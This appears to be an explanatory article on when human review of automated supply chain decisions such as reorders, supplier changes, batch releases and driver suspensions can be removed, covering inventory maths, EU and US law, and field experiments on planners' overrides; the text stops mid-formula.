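# Human review of automated supply chain decisions: when it can be removed, and what it costs to keep

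## What is automated in supply chains, and what human review means

Human review of automated supply chain decisions means that an employee checks what software proposes to buy, move or stock before the proposal takes effect. A supply chain is the series of firms, sites and transport links that brings a product from raw material to customer. Running one requires many small, repeated decisions about how much to order, from whom and by which route. Software has calculated these decisions for decades, but people have usually made the final choice. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still places this arrangement, in which a human expert accepts, adjusts or rejects the software's calculation, at the core of modern inventory management.

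A recommendation is a decision that software proposes and that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Review is the person's check of an individual decision before it takes effect, and an override is any change or rejection that results. The reviewer is usually called a planner, though retailers often say buyer or merchant.

### One order, from forecast to delivery

Early on Monday, for example, a supermarket chain's software forecasts how many cases of strawberries each store will sell on Thursday, using past sales, the calendar, the weather and any planned promotion. In the next step, replenishment, the software sets a stock target for each store, subtracts what the store already holds or has on order, and adds up the differences, which might total 1,200 cases. It then chooses a supplier, or splits the quantity between two growers according to price, capacity and past reliability. The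 result is a purchase order, which commits the chain to pay. Each product and its quantity form one order line, here "strawberries, 1,200 cases".

Other software chooses the carrier, the depot and the sequence of stops. If only 1,000 cases arrive on Thursday, a person or a program must also allocate them by choosing which stores go short. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) lists similar everyday choices, such as which customer to serve first in a shortage and which reserve stock to transfer after a jump in demand.

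A planner could check the work at any of these points. The purchase order is the obvious one, because a forecast is easy to recompute, while a grower who has accepted an order expects to be paid. But at that point the planner sees only the result of a long calculation. If the forecast counted a promotion twice, the screen shows only 1,200 where 700 would have been right, and the planner has to spot the error from that number.

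### How much to order

Whether 1,200 is a good number depends on how much it would cost to be too high or too low. Suppose one store earns $4 on every case it sells and loses $1 on every case it throws away at closing time. Demand is 8 cases on 10% of days, 9 on 20%, 10 on 40%, 11 on 20% and 12 on 10%. The store can decide how many cases to order by checking whether each extra case would make money on average.

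| Extra case | Chance it sells | Expected profit | Expected waste | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 90% | $3.60 | $0.10 | +$3.50 |
| 10th | 70% | $2.80 | $0.30 | +$2.50 |
| 11th | 30% | $1.20 | $0.70 | +$0.50 |
| 12th | 10% | $0.40 | $0.90 | −$0.50 |

The store should order 11 cases. In general, the best order is the smallest quantity whose chance of covering demand is at least p/(p+h), where p is the profit lost per unit short and h is the cost per unit left over. This ratio is called the critical fractile. Here it is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Ten cases would cover demand on only 70% of days, while 11 would cover it on 90%. If profit and waste were both $1 a case, the fractile would be 0.5 and the store should order 10. If profit were $19 a case and waste $1, the fractile would be 0.95 and the store should order 12.

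Deciding how much to order is harder when unsold products can be kept. In the version of the problem that Baek and colleagues study, leftover stock carries over to the next period, h is the cost of holding a unit for one period, and an order may take several periods to arrive or never arrive. Finding the best order exactly is then very difficult even for a single product, so firms use approximations. The fractile still determines how high the stock target should be.

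The strawberry store throws fruit away on 70% of days even though it orders the right amount. A planner who sees the waste and cuts the order to 10 will probably think the cut is prudent, but it costs the store an average of 50 cents a day. So a leftover or an empty shelf is weak evidence that a particular order was a mistake. The calculation also depends on a human decision, because somebody chose p. If an empty shelf sends customers to a rival for their whole weekly shop, $4 is far too low, and every order the software calculates will be too small, whether or not anyone reviews it.

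### How errors grow upstream

An order that looks reasonable for a shop can still cause problems for its suppliers. In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow from the shop back to the factory. For example, suppose a shop sells 100 tins a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock, and its wholesaler follows the same policy. Sales rise to 110 and stay there. The shop orders 110 tins to replace what it sold and 20 more to lift its stock from 200 to 220, so the wholesaler receives an order for 130. The wholesaler treats 130 as the new weekly demand, so it raises its stock target from 200 to 260 and orders 190 from the factory. A week later the shop orders only 110, which leaves the wholesaler overstocked, so it orders only 70. After a single 10% rise in sales, the factory has received orders for 100, then 190, then 70. Both firms calculated their orders correctly, and a reviewer at either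 firm who checked the order against the stock policy would have approved it. Gieger and Metzger warn of a related problem, in which competing firms whose systems use similar data and logic may all turn to the same suppliers and carriers at once.

### Three kinds of software

Fixed rules and optimisation are the oldest kind of supply chain automation. A rule might read "when stock falls below 40 cases, order enough to bring it back to 100". Optimisation searches for the cheapest plan that meets stated constraints, for example when loading trucks. The same inputs normally give the same answer, and a planner can trace how it was reached. The weakness of these methods is that they rely on assumptions that may be wrong. The rule that Baek and colleagues use as their baseline assumes that demand is stable and that orders arrive when promised, and it cannot detect that an order has gone missing.

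Trained models learn from past records how sales respond to factors such as price, season and weather. Often the model only forecasts sales, and a fixed rule turns the forecast into an order. Some firms and researchers instead train a model to output the order quantity directly, by rewarding it for simulated profit. Both kinds of model depend on past records, so their output is unreliable for a promotion unlike any earlier one.

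Language-model agents are systems built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that take actions over many steps. The agent that Baek and colleagues built works in a short loop:

1. In each period a program sends the language model the current stock, the deliveries in transit, past demand, the date and a description of the product. It adds the order that the fixed rule recommends, along with the rule's assumptions, so that the model has grounds for departing from it.
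2. The program also passes on notes that the model wrote in earlier periods, for example that deliveries are taking three periods and not the promised one.
3. The model returns an order quantity, a written rationale and, if needed, revised notes for next time.

They also tested the reverse, where the language model estimates demand and the fixed rule computes the order. Both combinations earned more on average than the rule or the language model alone.

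Real systems mix the three kinds in this way, so a manager who knows only that a product "uses AI" has little basis for deciding how closely to watch it. Knowing which component sets the final quantity is more useful. If a formula sets it, a planner can at least check the calculation, even if the estimate fed into it is bad. A language model can produce any quantity unless the firm has also set a hard limit, a fixed rule such as a maximum order value that the software cannot override without a person's approval.

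### What people do when software decides

In the most intensive form of human involvement, a person approves every decision, so no strawberry order goes out until the planner has agreed to it. Under exception handling, the software places ordinary orders itself and sends a planner only the unusual ones, perhaps those above a hard limit or from a new supplier. Under supervision, the software acts without approval while a person watches waste, shortages and spending, and can stop it. People can also set goals and limits, such as the values of p and h, the list of permitted suppliers and the maximum order. Most of these forms can be combined, and exception handling requires somebody to set the limits that define an exception.

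Baek and colleagues based a classroom experiment on a distinction between human control and human oversight, which they credit to Boute and Van Mieghem (2021). The 69 participants managed simulated stock. In one arrangement, the participant read the agent's recommendation and rationale, then entered every final order. In another, the agent placed orders itself, and the participant could give it written guidance every four periods. Approving each order is control in this sense, and periodic guidance is oversight. The labels are slightly misleading, because a person who can rewrite the agent's instructions also has plenty of control in the ordinary sense. Participants earned more when they entered the orders, although the researchers caution that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

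The more common "loop" terms are less clear, because sources define them differently. In *Increase Human and Machine Intelligence Through Reciprocal Augmentation*, written for the research firm Gartner, Tohamy (2021) describes people as "on the loop" when they rely heavily on analytics but still make the final decision, and "out of the loop" when software decides and executes while they supervise and step in when needed. MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies* reports that a 2026 survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, a warehouse technology company, uses "human-on-the-loop" for almost exactly the second arrangement. A policy that promises "a human on the loop" could therefore mean that somebody approves every order or that nobody does. The policy should specify who sees which decisions, and whether they see them before or after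 the supplier does.

People can keep control of an automated system without reviewing each decision. Where the law does not require a person's approval, the strawberry chain could send its orders without review and still choose the growers, cap the order value, stop the system when something goes wrong and have planners check a random sample of past orders. It would lose the chance to catch a particular order before the grower receives it. Survey answers often don't distinguish between reviewing each decision and keeping these other forms of control. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports that 84% of the 1,000 senior executives surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini said people must retain authority to validate AI-generated decisions. Some may want a person to approve every decision, while others may want only the power to intervene.

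### How far firms have gone by late 2026

Estimates of adoption differ widely. *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028* (Peachey, 2026) reported in November on an MIT and Mecalux survey in which 56% of organisations described their use of AI agents as large-scale or fully integrated. Capgemini found that 22% of firms had piloted or implemented agents in their supply chains, up from 16% in 2025. Gartner (2026) estimated that 5% of enterprises had adopted the agent features of supply chain software in 2025. A year's growth cannot plausibly explain gaps this large. The surveys asked different people about different things, warehouses in one case and whole supply chains in another. Mecalux also has an interest in the result, so none of the three figures should be treated as the overall adoption rate.

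Comparisons within one survey are safer because the same respondents answered under the same definitions. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, nearly 2,000 professionals in 21 countries reported that agents act without approval on inventory movements in 51% of the applications they described, on data corrections in 42%, on customer commitments in 22%, and on financial decisions in 12%. These are shares of applications, so they do not measure the proportion of decisions that goes unreviewed. Still, the order makes sense because a warehouse can usually move a pallet back. A purchase order is probably closer to a financial decision than to an inventory movement.

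Another survey found little use of AI in supply chains, though more in planning than in execution. The Association for Supply Chain Management and the Digital Supply Chain Institute scored AI use in 13 functions on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (fully autonomous). *Workforce Readiness is Bottleneck for Supply Chain AI Adoption* (MHL News) reports an average of 1.94, with demand planning highest at 2.28, supply and inventory planning at 2.12 and the handling of returned goods lowest at 1.59. Gartner expects autonomy in planning to grow slowly. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports its forecast that by 2030 only 5% of organisations that automate some planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. This is one firm's forecast, and the technology is changing fast. Surveys of AI use also leave out the simple reorder rules that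 some firms have long run unattended, so a low AI score does not mean that a planner reads every order.

Companies' own accounts are less detailed than the surveys. In May 2025 Walmart (2025) wrote that it was still weighing which actions agents could take alone and where human approval remained essential. Two months later Walmart (2025) described a system that reroutes inventory in Mexico before the stores open. A Walmart executive told Supply Chain Dive that the company's forecasting tools can adjust replenishment schedules when demand surges, without "constant manual intervention", though people may still intervene often. Walmart does not give the share of orders that go out unreviewed in any of these accounts.

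Josh Medow, chief executive of Mercury, a smaller medical shipping company, told TechTarget that he does not plan to let AI act on its own in decisions that involve many parties and complex judgments. His example was a delayed flight from Boston to London, which may mean finding another carrier, weighing the customer's options and updating the customs broker. In the same article, an executive at SAP said that firms can already let many lower-impact decisions run without human involvement. He gave no figures, and SAP has an interest in the claim because it sells supply chain software.

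## Which decisions must keep a human

The law requires a person to take or approve only a few supply chain decisions. Most of these affect somebody's livelihood, such as suspending a courier, or somebody's health, such as releasing a batch of medicine. For all other decisions, the firm has to judge whether a person's check would prevent losses that simpler safeguards would miss. Six questions help to sort them:

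1. Does a law, licence or contract require a person to decide?
2. If the decision is wrong, can somebody notice and undo it before the harm occurs?
3. How large is the worst loss it could plausibly cause?
4. Who would bear that loss?
5. Would one fault in the software repeat the same mistake across many decisions?
6. Would a reviewer know relevant facts that are missing from the software's data?

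If a law requires a person to be involved in a decision, the firm must keep one regardless of the other factors. Otherwise, how much protection the decision needs depends on whether it can be reversed, how large the loss could be, and who would bear it. Whether a person checking decisions one at a time can provide that protection depends on whether faults repeat and whether facts are missing.

A decision is reversible only if someone can notice and correct an error before it does harm. Suppose the supermarket chain sends its strawberry order on Monday and the grower picks on Wednesday. A planner who finds a mistake on Tuesday can cancel the excess at little cost, but one who finds it on Thursday has to pay for the fruit. If nobody would notice the mistake, the order is irreversible in practice, even if the contract allows cancellation. A firm can sometimes allow enough time for corrections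 without reviewing anything, for example by agreeing with the grower that Monday's order becomes firm only on Tuesday evening.

A hard limit on order value caps the cost of buying too much, but it doesn't prevent orders that are too small or missing, and a hospital that runs out of insulin may lose far more than the insulin would have cost. Who bears the loss also matters. When the chain risks only its own money, its managers can reasonably weigh that risk against the planners' wages. They have less right to do so when a customer might fall ill or a driver might lose a month's income, because those people gain little from the saving and never agreed to the risk.

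Reviewing decisions individually is a poor way to catch repeated faults. Suppose a bad data update lists a case of strawberries as 8 punnets when it holds 10. The order rises from 1,200 cases to 1,500, and a planner might attribute the increase to warm weather. If the same update affects 2,000 products whose orders normally average $4,000, the chain overspends by $2 million in a day, though each order looks plausible. A limit on total daily spending would probably catch the fault sooner than 2,000 separate checks.

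A better reason for review is that the planner may know facts the software lacks. For example, a grower may have phoned about hail damage that no database records. Even then, the firm could let the planner enter the damage into the software, which could use it for every store. Review is most useful when such facts are too varied or too sensitive to record this way.

### What the law requires

The legal duties specific to AI do not apply to most stock orders. They mainly cover software that makes decisions about people or keeps equipment safe.

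The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, mainly according to their purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists the areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices. Buying and storing goods is not among them. A fixed reorder rule written entirely by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI in any case.

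Employment is the area most likely to apply to supply chain firms. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a retail or logistics company whose software assigns shifts using workers' punctuality, ratings and record of declining shifts. Workers who rank lower may get fewer shifts and less pay, so the system is high-risk. A courier company's software that tracks parcels and tells an employee when one leaves its expected route is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate workers. A tool that suggests busy areas to couriers is not high-risk either, as long as they can ignore it without penalty and it keeps no record of who did. The same tracking software would probably become high-risk if the company began using it to rank drivers by how often their parcels went astray.

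The critical infrastructure category covers AI used in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but only where the AI is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes a system that detects overweight objects on vulnerable bridges and quaysides, but excludes one that forecasts energy demand. The same distinction applies to AI inside regulated products. Software that stops a warehouse robot from hitting people could be a safety component, but software that shortens the robot's route normally would not be.

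Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so an automated shift scheduler could comply without a manager signing off every shift. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, apart from some policing and border uses.

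These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A warehouse operator that installs a shift scheduler in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

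Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a firm cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement does not change what the system is for, according to Mondaq. The draft also treats linked systems as one when their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, so a firm could not avoid the class by splitting a scheduler into one agent that scores workers and another that assigns shifts.

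Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

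Article 22 protects natural persons (human beings), not companies, so it does not apply to an order for strawberries from a limited company. It probably does apply when software dismisses a warehouse worker or ends a self-employed haulier's contract, because both are people who lose income. In those cases the firm can either have a person make the decision, which is the only option that counts as review, or rely on an exception and offer human intervention afterwards.

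The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), contains the clearest requirement for a human decision. Any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does them equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". The platform must also give written reasons for such a decision. The directive protects self-employed people as well as employees, but it covers only digital labour platforms, which organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, using automated monitoring or decision-making. That includes a food delivery app but generally not a supermarket that employs its own drivers to deliver its own groceries.

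Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight states, including Germany, that had not even published a draft. A directive binds governments, and private companies generally owe its duties only once national law imposes them. A delivery app in Germany must already follow the GDPR but may not yet face a national rule requiring a person to make every suspension decision. Building a system that depends on the delay would be unwise, since the Commission can take late governments to court.

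In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act requires companies with registered securities to keep internal controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". A general authorisation can be a policy, such as letting software order up to $50,000 of goods a week from any approved supplier. Somebody with authority must therefore set the policy, but the law does not require a person to sign each purchase order. The company also needs records showing that the software stayed within the policy and that only authorised people could change the limits.

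### Five cases

| Decision | Legal duty to involve a person | Can someone undo it in time? | Worst loss, and who bears it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | None specific to AI | Usually, until the supplier ships | Waste or empty shelves; the firm | No review of each order, but hard limits |
| Large commitment to a new supplier | Usually only the firm's own spending rules | Rarely, after signature | Most of the contract's value; the firm | A person decides |
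| Dropping a supplier | Possibly the GDPR, if the supplier is a sole trader | Sometimes | Loss of a main customer; the supplier | A person decides |
| Releasing or recalling a batch | Yes for releasing medicines in the EU; generally no for food | Not after people consume it | Illness or death; the public | A person releases medicines and ends holds; software may impose holds |
| Suspending a delivery driver | Yes on platforms, where national law applies the directive; possibly the GDPR elsewhere | Not the lost pay or missed rent | Loss of livelihood; the driver | A person decides first |

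The routine strawberry reorder is the strongest candidate for removing review. Each loss is small, the firm bears it, and the supplier can often cancel the order. The main danger is a repeated fault, so the chain needs limits on total spending as well as on each order, and an alert for products that the software has unexpectedly stopped ordering. This reasoning doesn't apply to every reorder. A hospital may use the same formula to order a drug with a single manufacturer, but patients bear the loss and a substitute may not arrive in time.

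A large commitment to a new supplier needs human review. Suppose the software proposes to buy 60,000 cases over a season at $20 each, or $1.2 million in total, from a grower the chain has never used. The software has no delivery record for the grower, but a buyer can visit the farm, call its other customers and ask why it has so much unsold fruit. The chain must also make sure that the grower is not under sanctions. Software can compare names with the official lists, but a person often has to work out whether a near match is the same business. Such decisions are rare, so reviewing them takes little time. The chain could also begin with a trial order of 500 cases, which would limit the loss to $10,000 and start a delivery record.

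A person should decide whether to drop a supplier, and should hear the supplier's explanation first. Unlike a mistake in adding a supplier, a mistake in dropping one harms mostly the supplier. A grower who sells 70% of the crop to one chain may not survive until the chain notices its mistake. The records can also mislead. If the chain's own depot was turning lorries away, they may show only that the grower delivered late. The chain also has to watch for suppliers that it drops by accident. Software that splits orders by price and reliability might give a grower nothing for eight weeks without ever proposing to end the relationship. An alert after, say, three weeks without an order would let a buyer decide whether to keep the grower. The European Commission similarly reads "termination" of workers in the AI Act to cover any decision that deprives them of continued engagement.

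In the EU, a "qualified person", a specialist whom the manufacturer must appoint, has to certify each batch of medicine before it goes on sale, so software cannot take over the release. Separate draft EU manufacturing rules cover the use of AI in making medicines. Food law generally doesn't require a person to certify each batch, but food businesses must withdraw unsafe products. In both industries, holding a suspect batch is usually less dangerous than releasing it. If a refrigerated lorry's sensor shows that chicken spent six hours at 15°C, software should block the pallet at once, because the chicken could reach the shops while the block awaited approval. A person can decide later whether to destroy it. Software can also block a suspect product at the tills while people decide whether to announce a public recall. But an automatic hold on a product that people urgently need, such as the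 only available batch of a cancer drug, could itself harm patients, so a person must review it quickly.

The law most clearly favours a human decision when a platform suspends a driver. Reversing a suspension later may also come too late, because a driver who wins an appeal after four weeks may already have missed the rent. ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026) reports that nearly 14,000 people in Estonia work at least 50 hours a week on platforms. The driver's own account often matters too, since ten late deliveries might reflect bad driving, a closed bridge or a restaurant that never had the food ready. Waiting is dangerous when a customer reports that a driver is drunk, but a platform can keep someone on call who can decide within minutes. From December 2027, software that suspends drivers based on their behaviour would normally also count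 as high-risk under the AI Act, unless the exemption for older systems applies.

### Do high stakes always call for review?

Of the five cases, only the four with the most at stake keep a person somewhere in the process. This pattern does not by itself show that a person should review every high-stakes decision. Supporters of that rule can also cite accountability, the ability to contest a decision, and context that the software lacks.

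One argument for keeping a human reviewer is that somebody should answer for a serious decision. Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, told ERR News that there must never be a situation where "an algorithm takes away a person's livelihood", and that drivers must be able to find out why a platform blocked them. But a firm can assign responsibility without reviewing each decision, by naming the manager who approved the software, set its limits and chose to keep using it. It may be fairer to hold that manager responsible than a planner who had a few seconds to catch a mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

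People also need a way to contest decisions about them, but an appeal comes after the decision. The need for an appeal supports review beforehand only if waiting for one does serious damage, as it does to a suspended driver. A haulier who loses one delivery slot can reasonably complain afterwards and receive another. The argument from context assumes that the reviewer has the context. A buyer who knows the grower may have it, but an employee in a distant office who sees the same score as the software does not. Measurements of whether planners' overrides improve orders have given mixed results.

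High stakes are a good reason to want strong protection, but human review is only sometimes the strongest protection available. The refrigerated lorry and the pack-size error are both high-stakes exceptions to the general rule. Requiring approval before the lorry hold would make the outcome worse, and a person reading individual orders is unlikely to see the pack-size error, even with $2 million at stake.

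A more basic objection to the rule is that reviewers who lack time, information or authority can sign off on decisions without making them any safer. If two planners split 2,000 order lines and have an hour before the suppliers' deadline, they have 3.6 seconds for each line. That is enough time to notice an enormous number, which a hard limit would catch more reliably, but not to find out whether the forecast counted a promotion twice. The signatures may even do harm if managers loosen other safeguards because of them. Reviewers can also lack information when they have plenty of time. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner warns that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it can be unclear how a model reached its result.

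In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's removal of drivers it accused of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a person's score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Software that scores drivers for fraud could raise the same issue if staff nearly always follow the score. The UK tests for "meaningful human involvement", and its Article 22A, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling determined the decision.

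To check a decision properly, the reviewer needs to see more than the software's recommendation. For the strawberry order, that means current stock, the forecast, the promotion calendar and the change from last week. For the driver, it means the original complaints and the driver's reply, because the reviewer can assess very little from a fraud score of 87 alone. It helps if the reviewer assesses the evidence before seeing the recommendation, which can anchor their judgment. The reviewer also needs enough time to use this material and enough training to know where the software tends to fail.

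Authority is just as important, and firms can easily undermine it. A planner will reject few orders if each rejection needs a director's permission, if their bonus depends on accepting recommendations, or if they have to explain every override but not acceptances. The European Union's platform directive requires that the people who oversee automated decisions have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it forbids the platform to dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. Any firm could adopt the same rule for its planners. The reviewer must also be able to act before the decision takes effect, which rules out a queue that approves orders by default when nobody reaches them in time.

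A manager cannot tell from the override rate alone whether these conditions hold. Planners who change nothing may be inattentive, or the software may be right. The manager can learn more by asking a planner to explain a few recent approvals, checking how long each one took, and finding out what happened to the last person who stopped a large order. If the human check is nominal and no law requires it, the firm should repair it or replace it with an effective control, such as a spending limit or a later order deadline. If the law requires a person, the firm has to give that person the necessary time, information and authority, even if that means automating fewer decisions.

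## What reviewers improve and what they make worse

Planners' overrides raise profit on some products and lower it on others. In two large field experiments at car-parts retailers, overrides reduced profit by 5.77% in one and raised it by 4.92% in the other. A firm cannot tell from results like these how its own planners' overrides affect profit, so it has to measure the effect.

### How to measure the value of review

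The supermarket chain first needs a log of every order line, including the lines that planners don't change. The log should hold the software's original recommendation, the quantity the planner approved, the reason for any change, and the sales and waste that followed. If the ordering system overwrites the recommendation when a planner changes it, nobody can work out what effect the change had.

Some losses don't appear even in a complete log. Suppose the software recommends 11 cases of strawberries for a store, the planner orders 9, and all 9 sell by mid-afternoon. Nobody knows whether the other two would have sold. If the planner instead raises an order from 10 to 12 and two cases are left at closing, the store knows exactly what the override cost. The log therefore makes raising an order look worse than cutting one.

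Comparing the lines planners changed with the lines they left alone is a bigger mistake, because planners don't choose lines at random. Suppose the chain places 1,000 order lines a day, of which 800 are ordinary and earn $50 each. The other 200 involve a promotion or a damaged crop, and would earn $20 each on the software's figures but $30 each after a planner corrects them. If the planner changes only those 200, overridden lines earn $30 each and the rest earn $50. The overrides seem to lose $20 each, but they actually gain $10 each, or $2,000 a day. The comparison can also make planners look better than they are. A planner who mostly adjusts best sellers might reduce earnings from $120 to $110 a line and still beat the average for untouched lines.

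The solution is to choose at random which decisions run without review. A company can send a random share of order lines straight to the supplier and compare their profit with that of the reviewed lines. Or it can have planners review everything as usual, then discard a random share of their overrides and place the orders that the software recommended. In the example, the first trial has to detect an average gain of $2 a line across all 1,000 lines. The second has to detect $10 a line among the 200 that the planner changed, which will usually be easier. But the second trial saves no labour while it runs, and planners may behave differently if they know which overrides will count.

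Whichever option the chain chooses, it should compare lines by the group they were randomly assigned to. If a planner hears about an unreviewed order and phones the grower to correct it, that line still counts as unreviewed. The chain should exclude from the trial any orders that could cause a serious error, which is a rare mistake whose loss is many times the ordinary one. The trial therefore can't measure the value of reviewing those orders.

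Order lines can also affect one another. If unreviewed strawberries run out, shoppers may buy raspberries that a planner ordered, and the sale is counted as a benefit of review. Assigning similar products to the same group reduces this problem. The chain could instead alternate weeks with and without review, but then stock left over from one week affects the next week's results. This is a serious problem for tins but a minor one for strawberries, which the store throws away at closing.

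### Two experiments at car-parts retailers

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer that ignored a random selection of its buyers' overrides. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes why the buyers' job was hard. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, customers whose cars have broken down will not wait for a delivery, and stock turns over only about once a year.

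The retailer had built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, the weather and the part's history. The tool recommended removing weak sellers from the shelves. Buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts.

The trial ran for 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts. The main analysis used the 4,397 parts that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores, since the rest had too few stores to compare. For each of these parts, a random 15% of stores followed the tool whatever the buyer had decided, and the other 85% followed the buyer. Because the trial compared the same part in different stores, the comparison does not depend on which parts buyers chose to defend.

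Following the buyers' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average, but the effect depended on the product's age. George Mason University reports that overrides raised profit by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage (those new to the market). Overrides lowered profit for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority. The evidence for the gain on new parts is also stronger than the evidence for the overall loss. When the researchers varied their assumptions and samples, the gain stayed significant at the 1% level, while the overall loss often reached only the 10% level.

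Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a different role for people, in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast but an inventory algorithm used that forecast to make the stocking decision. The experiment covered 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, handled by 24 merchants. It compared products for which the algorithm used the merchants' forecasts with products that ran without human intervention. Letting merchants adjust the forecast raised profit by 4.92% on average.

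The gain came mainly from the products that already earned the most. The researchers ranked products by gross margin, calculated as the previous year's unit sales times margin per unit, and measured the effect in standard deviations of profit.

| Products, ranked by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Effect of merchants' adjustments on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | +0.50 |
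| Second tenth | 21.0% | +0.23 |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | +0.07 |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | 6.2% | No clear effect |
| Seventh and eighth tenths | 2.2% | −0.04 and −0.03 |
| Bottom two tenths | 0.5% | Close to zero |

Merchants also helped more with growth products and with products from large suppliers. The benefit was 0.46 standard deviations larger for growth products, although there were only 521 of them, about 3% of the total. The researchers explain these patterns by motivation, opportunity and ability. Merchants have more reason to be careful with a profitable part, more room to improve a forecast based on little history, and better information when the supplier is large.

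### Missing facts and repeated calculations

The two experiments may show that people help when they supply facts the software lacks and hurt when they redo its calculation. The results for new parts support the first claim. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually takes it to a dealer, who buys parts from the original manufacturers. Those manufacturers can see which parts are failing before an independent retailer has sold any. According to George Mason University, the researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers exchange such information all the time.

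The second half seems to fit too, because merchants lost money when they replaced the software's decision and made money when they changed only its forecast. But the experiments differed in other ways, and the choice of products alone could explain the contrast. The 2020 experiment included only parts that the tool recommended removing, so buyers could override it only by keeping them. The 2025 experiment included the chain's best sellers, which produced nearly all the gain. Adjustments to its less profitable products had no effect or did harm. If that experiment had covered only weak sellers, merchants might have lost money there too, even though they were changing only an input.

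Merchants also intervened far more often than gaps in the system's information would justify. Kesavan and colleagues report that merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, and almost as often in the less profitable half as in the more profitable half. Merchants are unlikely to have had private information about that many products. Their changes still raised profit on the more profitable established products, perhaps because they asked suppliers more questions about those products or took more care with them.

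Laboratory experiments separate the two explanations better. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products while showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving each the same weight whether or not they knew anything useful. A planner with this habit who expects 1,400 cases when the software forecasts 1,000 might always order 1,200. That is too many on an ordinary day, and perhaps too few on the day of a festival that only the planner knows about. The habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, and getting them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced it by 34%.

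The question reviewers are asked also matters. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't have. In experiments with students and online workers, the second question led to more accurate predictions. The paper's theory is that people who make a whole forecast must process the weather, the season and past sales again, and make random errors in doing so. A planner who only has to answer "150 more cases, because of the festival" avoids those errors. These experiments are the most direct support for the claim that redoing the calculation does harm, though the participants were not professional planners.

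Two other sources also suggest that people help more by giving information to an algorithm than by making the final decision. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal *Management Science*, describes eight experiments by Flicker (2025) on a method that corrects a manager's forecast for bias and calculates the order from it. The method beat both the managers' own orders and the algorithmic benchmarks. Walton College's *using automation as a tool in forecasting* reports success with a company's field data when forecasters shared their information and let the algorithm take over. The classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues is a partial exception, since participants earned more by entering final orders than by giving a language model periodic guidance.

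Having a relevant fact is still not enough to improve a forecast. Let ε be the software's error, the amount by which its forecast exceeds demand, and let η be the planner's adjustment. Kesavan and colleagues express the variance of the error after the adjustment as:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

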